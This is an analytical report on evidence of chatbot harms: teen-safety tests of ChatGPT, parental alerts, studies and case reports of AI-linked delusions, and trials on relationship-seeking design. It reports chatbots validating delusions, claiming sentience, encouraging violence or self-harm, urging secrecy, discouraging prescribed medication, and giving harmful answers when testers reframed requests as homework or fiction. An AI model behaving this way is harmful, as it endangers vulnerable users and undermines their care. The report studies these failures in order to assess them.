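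The institute also required a score of at least 95% on each of five severe harms, and a single lower score meant an "unacceptable" rating on safety. ChatGPT fell short on three: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and beliefs detached from reality, as in psychosis or mania. The threshold is strict, but ChatGPT missed it by a wide margin on eating disorders. After the launch, 88% of its replies about suicide and self-harm and 83% of those about eating disorders included a crisis resource.

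Clinicians judged much of the advice in the replies sound, and in some areas better than before. But only 13% of ChatGPT's replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, down from virtually all of them before the launch. The earlier questions often checked whether the teenager was in immediate danger. If a girl writes that a friend has said goodbye and stopped answering, for example, a counsellor would want to know where the friend is. The replies had also become shorter but harder to read, with the reading level rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. In one conversation about disordered eating, ChatGPT asked the tester after an hour to rate it on the App Store.

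In *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI said its own, larger-scale data showed more hotline resources appearing to users under 18 during the period of the tests. Both findings could be true, because a rise in the number of hotline messages could mean that more teenagers were using ChatGPT after the summer holidays, or that it was showing hotlines to people who did not need them. In the institute's test, it gave a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about ADHD, none of which called for one. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would need to show what share of teenagers in a crisis saw a hotline.

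### Friendship and breaks

The protections against emotional dependence had little effect. The institute sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar subjects from accounts for users aged 13 and 17, and most replies were much the same after the launch as before. ChatGPT named a favourite colour and agreed to talk all night, though it added a note about sleep. When a prompt said that friends thought the user talked to ChatGPT too much, it accepted their concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

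When a tester described a risk from another person, such as a stranger online, ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult. It rarely suggested this when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT itself, which OpenAI's promise was meant to cover.

The institute also objected to phrases such as "I understand" and "that sounds upsetting" because they imply that the chatbot has feelings. This criticism is harder to accept, because a chatbot that avoided all such phrases might seem cold to a teenager in distress.

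The testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions in which they spread close to 400 prompts over several chats. OpenAI's finding that nearly half of teenagers paused soon after a reminder is therefore weak evidence about heavy users who often start new chats, because they may never see one. Parents can also set Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down, but a teenager can get round these by changing a setting on their device.

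### Harmful answers on four accounts

CCDH, which changed its name in 2026 to the Center for Countering Digital Harm, tested ChatGPT in October for its report *Safety Not Found*. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the method. The researchers set up one free account each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada, with a stated age of 13 and a link to a parent account. They asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions from each account, starting a new conversation for each one. Ten questions were about eating disorders, ten about substance abuse, and ten about suicide and self-harm.

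The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful. Some of these included crisis resources alongside dangerous information. The researchers then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71 conversations, often presenting the question as homework, research or fiction. They got a harmful answer in 49 of these, bringing the total to 98 (82%). OpenAI paused the Irish account before the researchers had finished, and they counted the incomplete attempts as safe.

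The 82% depends heavily on how long the researchers kept trying. If each further attempt had only an 11% chance of producing a harmful answer, ten attempts would produce at least one about 69% of the time (1 − 0.89¹⁰), which is the share of the 71 conversations that failed. So the result is a reasonable measure of how well ChatGPT withstands a determined teenager, but a weaker measure of how it responds to one who asks once and accepts a refusal.

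The 120 answers also carry less information than answers to 120 independent users would. Answers on the same account may be alike because they share a country, settings and perhaps a version of the model. Statisticians can estimate how much information is lost:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number per account, and r measures how alike the answers on one account are, from 0 (no more alike than answers on different accounts) to 1 (all the same). If r were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, CCDH's 120 answers would give as much information as about 31 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 41% would be about 17 percentage points instead of 9. If r were 1, they would give only as much as four. Asking every account the same 30 questions reduces the information further, because ChatGPT is likely to answer the same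 question similarly each time, and independent users would have worded their questions differently.

CCDH's results seem to conflict with the institute's finding that ChatGPT generally did not provide dangerous information. The difference may come from the prompts. Many of the institute's testers described a crisis and checked whether ChatGPT offered help, while CCDH chose questions that might draw out harmful information. The two groups may also have graded replies by different standards, especially replies that mixed good advice with bad. Each group could grade a sample of the other's transcripts to find out how much of the difference comes from grading.

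The 41% is lower than the 53% in CCDH's 2025 audit, but this does not show that ChatGPT improved. The 53% came from an API test with different prompts and no teenage account, before parental controls existed. That test also used GPT-4o, an older model, according to Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The 2025 researchers also held conversations in the app on three accounts for 13-year-olds, according to Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake friend* (2025). Those conversations were closer to the 2026 test, but the 53% does not come from them.

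### Did parents get a warning?

To find out what triggers an alert, the Youth AI Safety Institute linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts. Testers then explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for anything from under five minutes to an hour. The parent accounts received no alerts. The institute's tests that ran for weeks produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first crisis message. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on the subject. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a message is.

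OpenAI replied that "the bulk" of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less time and others for more, but did not say how many of each. OpenAI's objection therefore weakens the test but does not explain every missing alert. The delay is also a gap in the protection, and OpenAI's help page did not mention it until after the tests. A parent who linked accounts during a crisis might have wrongly assumed that the alerts were already on.

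CCDH avoided this problem by waiting at least a day after linking its accounts. Brinsa reports that the British and Irish parent accounts received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parent accounts received none, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. The fast alerts are evidence against the institute's theory, because these accounts did not have weeks of sensitive history. Incomplete linking also can't be the only reason alerts fail, since two of CCDH's accounts received none.

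CCDH tested only four accounts, too few to establish how often alerts work. Two of the four parents got an alert, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The results also don't show that alerts work better in Europe, because if two of the four accounts had failed at random, there was a one-in-three chance that both would be on the same side of the Atlantic.

ChatGPT sent parents only three alerts for 120 test conversations, but half the parent accounts received at least one. Newsroom America carried CCDH's claim that ChatGPT failed to notify parents "in almost all cases", which is true if each conversation counts as a case. But a parent does not need a separate alert for each question.

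None of the four got an alert about eating disorders, although CCDH judged half of ChatGPT's first answers on that subject harmful. This is weaker evidence of a failure than it seems, because the alert system responds to signs that the teenager is in danger, not to harmful answers. A teenager who asked about dieting out of curiosity could get a harmful answer without seeming ill. The institute's testers, who described symptoms in detail, did get one eating disorder alert.

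More sensitive alerts would reach more parents but also produce more false alarms, and some teenagers might stop confiding in ChatGPT or unlink their accounts. OpenAI could probably still act faster, because the institute found that some mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure.

### Children who register as adults

Alerts and content limits don't help much if ChatGPT treats a child as an adult. The institute's testers posed as young adolescents on accounts with a stated age of 19 and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days. They talked about middle school and puberty, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teenage version.

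OpenAI told Fried that it relies on several signals rather than stated age alone and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. It said that users get some extra protection during that time, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens. A seven-day test therefore can't show whether the system would eventually have identified these users, but a child in distress could have many conversations in two weeks. OpenAI could apply the full teenage protections as soon as someone says they are 13, since an adult whom it misclassifies can have them removed by verifying their age.

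### Other apps that children use

OpenAI also objected that CCDH's method is not applied consistently across AI products. That would matter for a ranking of chatbots, but not for whether ChatGPT's safeguards work. *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, from the child-safety testing project KORA Bench, compares 11 apps. An AI model posed as a child aged 10 to 12 or 13 to 17 in conversations with the apps, and another model graded the conversations for 26 risks, from grooming to loss of privacy. It failed 47% of the 1,144 conversations. The project then combined these grades with checks of each app's settings and policies. The highest grade was a B, earned by one app, and the lowest was an E.

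Most apps handled explicit subjects such as sexual abuse well but did worse when the danger was less obvious. Seven of the 11 apps coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties, and ten accepted a child's full name, address and school routine without a warning. Apps with reassuring settings and policies sometimes responded badly in conversation, so safety features are a poor guide to how safe an app is.

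The 47% doesn't measure how well teenage accounts work, because the testers set up a child's profile only when an app required one. It also can't be compared with CCDH's 41%, since KORA Bench tested many more kinds of risk, including cheating in exams. The testers ran about 104 conversations on each app, or two for each combination of risk and age group, so an app's result on any single risk is very uncertain.

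Companies run similar tests on one another. Ticong (2026) reports in *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* that contractors for Meta used fake teenage accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. Such tests could help Meta compare its safeguards with its rivals', but Meta would have an incentive to publish only results that made it look good.

### Interests on both sides

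CCDH gains attention and influence when it finds failures, and it says its 2025 research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. Common Sense Media also campaigns on children's safety, but ABC News reports that it receives money from OpenAI and other technology companies whose products it rates. It gave ChatGPT its worst rating even though this funding might have made it lenient. Its account is more convincing than CCDH's because it also reported the safeguards that worked and let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors.

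OpenAI has a commercial interest in its product and is defending itself against lawsuits. Its point about linking accounts was a useful correction. Outsiders can open teenage accounts and repeat the campaigners' tests, but they can't check OpenAI's claim about hotlines. OpenAI has begun publishing the results of its own tests of how its models treat users under 18, but these don't cover parental alerts. The company could resolve much of the dispute over alerts by publishing how long they take to arrive and how many flagged conversations its reviewers decide not to report.

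## What do accounts of serious harm show?

In many accounts of serious harm, someone spends weeks or months in intense conversation with a chatbot, develops delusions (false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence), and withdraws from friends, family or work. In chat logs, chatbots often endorsed such beliefs. It is less clear whether the chatbots caused the delusions, because many of the people had an earlier illness or another risk factor, such as drug use.

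### The 185 accounts

The Human Line Project is a Canadian support group for people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. Between August 2025 and February 2026, it received 237 responses to a form on its website. Researchers at King's College London removed duplicates and responses with too little detail, which left 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners and others. They published their analysis, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, in September 2026.

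Two raters with clinical experience read each account and rated features such as mania or job loss as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements, and the researchers counted only features rated as present.

The researchers found delusions in 102 accounts (55.1%), and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. They found compulsive use in 24 accounts (13.0%), counting only cases with poor control and at least one other sign. Isolation appeared in 105 accounts, hospital admission in 39 and job loss in 31. Four of the second-hand accounts described a death by suicide.

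The two raters initially disagreed about delusions in 54 of the 185 accounts (kappa 0.52, or moderate agreement), so the 55.1% figure depends partly on the third rater's judgement. For example, if a woman writes that her husband "thinks the chatbot is alive", he might be certain of it, or he might drop the idea if a friend challenged him. Raters often can't tell which from a short account written months later. The two raters always agreed about deaths by suicide.

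First-hand and second-hand accounts also differed widely.

| Feature rated as present | First-hand accounts | Second-hand accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight (not recognising that one is ill) | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
| Compulsive use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
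| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

People who have lost insight are unlikely to report it, and relatives may have written mostly about the more severe cases. The relatives' form also asked directly about isolation, which probably raised the reported rate. But relatives often know little about what the chatbot wrote or how hard the person tried to stop.

Among people who wrote about their own experience, 54.7% had a previous psychiatric diagnosis. The figure for all 185 accounts is 32.4%, which is probably too low because relatives were not asked about earlier diagnoses.

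Two of the researchers, Hamilton Morrin and Thomas Pollak, receive OpenAI funding for other mental health research, which could be a reason to understate the harm. Another author, Etienne Brisson, runs the Human Line Project, whose mission could be a reason to overstate it. The researchers state that OpenAI had no role in the study, that the King's team coded the accounts independently, and that the Human Line Project received no fee for the data.

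### Nineteen people's chat logs

Most of the 185 accounts describe the chatbot's behaviour from memory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the conversations themselves, using 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Some of these people came through the Human Line Project and some through journalists. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. All 19 people had delusions, which is expected because the researchers left out logs with no sign of them.

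The researchers defined 28 behaviours to look for, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A version of Google's Gemini then scored how well each message matched each definition, using the three previous messages as context. Gemini found sycophancy, such as flattery, in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and in 21.2% it claimed or implied that it was sentient.

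Some of these shares are probably too high. In a check on 280 randomly chosen messages, Gemini flagged the behaviour being checked for in 49, while a majority of human raters saw it in only 25. Human raters confirmed 13 of the 14 messages Gemini had flagged for claims of sentience, but only 4 of the 13 it had flagged for grand significance.

Because the messages are in order, the researchers could also measure which kinds of messages tended to follow others. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would express it too within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual odds. Judging from the published counts, the usual chance was probably about 31%, which would mean it rose to about 77%. The odds that the chatbot would claim or imply sentience were also higher, at 3.9 times the usual odds.

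After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued, on average, more than twice as long as it did otherwise. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn to it.

The researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 and 82 of them respectively. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or assisted self-harm 9.9% of the time. After violent thoughts, it discouraged violence 16.7% of the time and encouraged it 33.3% of the time. (One passage in the paper gives the last figure as 17%, apparently by mistake.)

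These rates are uncertain because the researchers did not check all the chatbots' replies by hand. In the validation sample, human raters confirmed only three of ten replies that Gemini had flagged as assisting violence, and three of ten for self-harm. Only two of the 19 people sent five or more violent messages, so the figures on violence may mostly reflect a couple of conversations. But some replies were clearly dangerous. When one user wanted to kill employees of an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend, the chatbot suggested he first try to resurrect her, and then take revenge if he still wanted to.

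For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had experienced one. Participants often recalled first using the chatbot for practical tasks, then relying on it for emotional support or treating it as an intellectual authority. Some lost sleep or money, or contacted strangers about what they believed they had discovered.

But people forget, or never notice, much of what a log records. All 19 logs contained at least five messages in which the chatbot endorsed a delusion, while only half of the 102 accounts with delusions clearly mentioned validation. So an account that does not mention it is weak evidence that the chatbot behaved well. The logs also show how some beliefs persisted after being challenged. One user gave the chatbot articles and comments from acquaintances that contradicted the idea that it was sentient, and the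 chatbot dismissed them.

### What doctors have recorded

Clinical records avoid some of the problems of self-selection, because they cover everyone who received care and not only people who blame a chatbot. Researchers at Aarhus University searched psychiatric notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The notes covered 53,974 patients in one Danish region, and the terms appeared in the notes of 126. For 38 of these patients, the notes were consistent with a harmful effect, including 11 with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five with eating disorders. Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to learn about their condition.

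The 38 make up 0.07% of the patients. It is a coincidence that this equals OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis or mania, since Danish staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and most of the 38 had problems other than psychosis or mania. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in an article by Healthcare in Europe. He also thinks part of the increase over time came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots. In Aarhus University's *New research*, he advises people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious about using chatbots. According to the study, clinical notes are not evidence of cause.

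Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients who had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI in their notes. Chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 of these patients, while 17 had used AI harmlessly, for example to find recipes. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot.

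The first group makes up 0.013% of all the patients. Bergson and colleagues suggest that this figure agrees with OpenAI's estimates, but it covers more than three years, while OpenAI's estimates cover a single week of conversations. It also depends on what clinicians happened to write down, so the number of affected patients at Vanderbilt could be much higher.

Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 users whose chatbot use was harmless. People may be especially vulnerable early in the illness, but clinicians may also ask new patients more questions. Even patients having a first psychotic episode may have been unwell before. Of the 28, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients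 and set off new ones in only three previously healthy people.

### Four patients

Case reports cover far fewer people but describe the course of an illness in detail. One Danish man in his twenties had no personal or family history of mental illness. While writing his master's thesis, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the next four weeks, he came to believe he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT endorsed these beliefs and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He contacted politicians. His family eventually took him to hospital, where doctors detained him.

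He told staff that some of his ideas had come from ChatGPT, but they didn't ask him more about it. His psychiatrist read the log only months later. The log showed how grandiose his beliefs had been, and his doctors settled on a diagnosis of a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. Seven months after leaving hospital, he was well and working full time. He is certain that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT, and his doctors agree. But he had also been under strain from serious illness in his family, and nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot.

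*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a British case in which drugs were a more likely cause than the chatbot. A man in his thirties became manic after taking several drugs at a recreational event, and slept about five hours in six nights. He asked ChatGPT about his "spiritual awakening" and later, in hospital, about mania. It gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also told him that he might be "a prototype for what's next" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic drug his doctors had prescribed. He refused the drug in the emergency department, partly because of that advice. A chatbot can therefore interfere with treatment even if it didn't help cause the illness.

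In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old American woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), took prescription stimulants, and had slept too little. Her psychosis returned three months later, after she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily. Her doctors could not isolate the effect of any one of these factors.

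*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he was referred for treatment. He showed only limited improvement after six weeks of medication, and in the meantime he had begun spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His psychosis clearly began before his heaviest chatbot use, so the remaining question is whether the conversations slowed his recovery.

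### A new theme for an old illness?

People with psychosis have long built new technology into their delusions. In 1919 a psychoanalyst described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and later patients believed that radio and television were sending them secret messages. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson treat delusions about chatbots as part of this pattern. On this view, a man who believes in 2026 that ChatGPT has chosen him for a mission might have believed the same about his television in 1976. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI without any recorded chatbot use fit this account well.

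But a television broadcasts the same programme to everyone, whereas a chatbot answers the individual and can add to the story. Carlbring and Andersson accept that this is new, and that a fluent reply can seem personal or authoritative. Morrin led a review of media reports of such cases, published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026. It concluded that chatbots "might validate or amplify" delusions, particularly in people already vulnerable to psychosis, according to Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*. In an earlier analysis of 17 reported cases, Morrin had called the effect "a sort of echo chamber for one", quoted in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. Both papers relied on press reports, which rarely include a full psychiatric assessment.

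The two views make different predictions about chat logs. If the chatbot only supplies a theme, its messages should reveal nothing about what the user will write next beyond what the user's own earlier messages reveal. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this on the logs from the same 19 people. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later delusional messages more likely, and this influence fades with every turn:

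log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + influence of the user's earlier messages + influence of the chatbot's earlier messages

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The model estimates how strong four kinds of influence are and how fast each one fades.

| Influence of delusional messages | Initial strength | Share left after one turn | Average accumulated strength |
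|---|---|---|---|
| User's on the chatbot | 5.68 | 22% | 0.24 |
| Chatbot's on the user | 1.25 | 42% | 0.38 |
| User's on their own later messages | 1.01 | 75% | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's on its own later messages | 1.25 | 76% | 1.09 |

Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. Its average strength of 0.38 means that it raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by nearly half. The largest effect overall was the chatbot's effect on its own later replies. Once it had endorsed a delusion, the odds that it would do so again roughly tripled.

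When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model, the model fitted the logs much worse. The test statistic was 2,988, and about 8 would have been statistically significant. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots merely echoed their users, but it does not prove that chatbots made anyone worse. Someone who slept less each night might write more and more delusional messages. The chatbot's replies reflect the user's state, so they could predict those messages without causing them. The labels also contain errors, since a language model assigned them. An experiment would settle the question, but it would be unethical because it would involve trying to make people delusional.

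In *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin write that no reported case has established that AI caused a delusion. They leave open whether chatbots trigger delusions, amplify them or are merely incorporated into them. The answer may differ between patients. The Danish man's case is the best candidate for triggering, while most of the Vanderbilt cases look like amplification.

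### What incident databases count

Public incident databases collect reports of harm from every kind of AI, from self-driving cars to chatbots. A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit a report and editors group reports about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds news articles automatically and uses AI to sort them by industry, type of harm and who was affected.

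The monitor's entry on the Danish records study shows how unreliable a count of incidents can be. The entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), counts the whole study as one incident, although the study found 38 patients with possible harm. Its AI-written explanation also contains the claim that chatbot use "directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides, a causal claim that the Danish researchers expressly avoided.

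Because these databases depend heavily on the news, their counts rise when journalists take an interest in a subject. A suicide that leads to a lawsuit may receive hundreds of articles and a database entry, while a similar death that no newspaper covers is left out of the database. Press coverage can also bring new cases to light. The Danish man came forward after reading an article about chatbot delusions in the United States, in which the newspaper reported that it had looked for Danish cases and found none. A database that relied on the press would have recorded its first Danish case soon after that article, although he had fallen ill months earlier.

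Journalists can also find many cases at once by asking for them. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the New York Times about their patients' chatbot use, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health). A Vanderbilt psychologist described seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Some of these seven may also be among the 28 in the Vanderbilt records.

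The totals cannot be added together because they overlap. By early 2026 the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases, and reporters had linked at least 14 deaths to such episodes, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). The Human Line Project also supplied the 185 accounts and some of the 19 logs, and several people whose logs the researchers studied had already appeared in the press. One person could therefore be counted in four or five totals.

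### Why the reports give no rate

It is tempting to divide the number of reports by the number of users. ChatGPT features in 126 of the 185 accounts and had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026, which works out at one report for every seven million users. But the number of reports depends on two unknowns:

number of genuine reports = number of people harmed × share of them who report it

The 126 accounts would represent 1,260 people if one in ten people harmed by ChatGPT had filled in the form, and 1.26 million if only one in 10,000 had. The accounts don't show which is closer, and few people have heard of the Human Line Project. Some of the 126 might have become just as ill without a chatbot, which would make the true number lower.

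Drug regulators face the same problem with reports of suspected side effects. They don't use the reports to estimate how often side effects occur, but several similar descriptions of an unusual reaction can help them decide what to look for in larger studies. The chatbot accounts are useful in the same way. Grandiose beliefs were 1.7 times as common as persecutory ones, which the King's team thinks might reflect sycophancy. Belief that an AI is conscious is also prominent in both the accounts and the logs. Many episodes began around the time of an unusually sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which may be another clue, although more people were also using chatbots by then.

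Moore and colleagues built a test, *DelusionEval*, from real chat logs. Mehta and colleagues recommend also testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, because its earlier replies had such a lasting effect.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The comparison could show whether symptoms or heavy chatbot use came first, which neither the logs nor the records can reliably show alone. To find out whether chatbots make patients worse, the researchers would also need to follow similar patients who don't use chatbots.

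## Does chatbot design cause these harms?

Randomised trials have shown that a chatbot's design can affect how attached people become to it, how sure they are of being right in a quarrel, and how satisfied they are with their social lives. Most of these effects were small, and three or four weeks of use barely changed people's general wellbeing. No trial has tested whether a design feature causes delusions, suicide or severe compulsive use, so the evidence on those harms is indirect.

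### Why lonely children use AI more

In its March 2026 survey, Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users, and 33% of those who used it less often or never. The Jed Foundation found a similar pattern in its partner schools, where students who used AI when in distress were more likely than others to report poor mental health and past suicidal thoughts or attempts, according to NPR. The question itself creates part of that link, because students who are rarely in distress have few chances to use AI while distressed.

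Such links have three possible explanations. Using AI might make children lonelier, for example by replacing time with friends. Lonely children might turn to AI for company. Or something else might cause both, such as moving to a new town, which can leave a child with no friends nearby and many free evenings.

To explain the whole gap in loneliness, an outside cause such as difficulty making friends would have to be much more common among daily AI users. Suppose that 80% of children who struggle to make friends feel lonely, compared with 30% of other children, and that AI affects nobody's loneliness. If 48% of daily users struggled to make friends, but only 6% of children who rarely or never used AI did, the loneliness rates would be 54% and 33%, matching the survey. The real difference in friendships is unlikely to be that large, so this factor alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap,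 though several smaller ones together could.

Researchers can learn more by questioning the same children twice, a year apart, and estimating two equations:

loneliness next year = a × loneliness now + b × AI use now

AI use next year = c × AI use now + d × loneliness now

If AI use makes children lonelier, b should be above zero, meaning that among equally lonely children, the heavier users are lonelier a year later. If loneliness leads children to use AI, d should be above zero. Both could be true. But hidden causes can still distort these results unless AI use is randomly assigned. For example, a divorce might increase a child's AI use this month and loneliness later in the year.

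Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest that children with worse mental health seek out AI and that using it may make their problems worse. Her team's study of middle school students in one state was still unpublished at the end of October 2026. In Huang and colleagues' study of Chinese adolescents, by contrast, distress predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later distress.

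The longest study of companion chatbot users also leaves the direction of causation uncertain. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and less time with people was associated with lower wellbeing.

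An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) in intensity of use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Each standard deviation less of that time went with wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two figures gives the indirect link through socialising, which was only about 0.02 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues measured current chatbot use, socialising and wellbeing in the same survey, so someone who became unhappy, withdrew from friends and then turned to Character.AI would produce the same pattern as someone whose chatbot use came first.

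### What the MIT and OpenAI trial randomised

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or free choice). Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI and the rest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

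In the trial's best-known finding, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers accounted for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, with averages ranging from 1 minute a day to nearly 28, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes. For example, a breakup during the trial might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.

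The assigned features had small and sometimes surprising effects. Among people who spent equal time with ChatGPT, those using either of the two voices were less lonely and less dependent than those using text. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. In this trial, a more human-sounding chatbot was not worse for its users, at least for those who used it for a few minutes a day.

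Even these comparisons are less reliable than they look, because they match people on time spent, which partly undoes the randomisation. Participants with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, and those with text for 4.4. Someone who typed for 6 minutes was therefore keener than the typical participant who spoke for 6 minutes. If keener users become more dependent, text would look worse than voice at equal times even if the mode had no effect.

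Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole trial. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused either change.

### Chatbots that seek a relationship

A larger British trial tested friendliness itself. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. They identified a pattern of activity inside an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B, that made it seek a relationship with the user, for example by expressing feelings, claiming life experiences and showing personal interest. They could then turn this behaviour up or down:

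adjusted activity = normal activity + λ × relationship-seeking pattern

At λ = 0 the model behaved normally. At +1 it was very warm and personal, and at −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five λ settings, to emotional or political topics, and to a version with or without memory of earlier chats. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

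| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding | Emotional compared with political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood (0–100) | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the chatbot (0–100) | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information (0–100) | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.06 |

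Relationship-seeking chatbots also left people about six points sadder when conversations ended. This is good evidence that design can increase attachment, because people were randomly assigned to the different versions. Attachment was strongest at the moderate setting of +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like a setting of about +0.3, so making current chatbots a little warmer might strengthen attachment.

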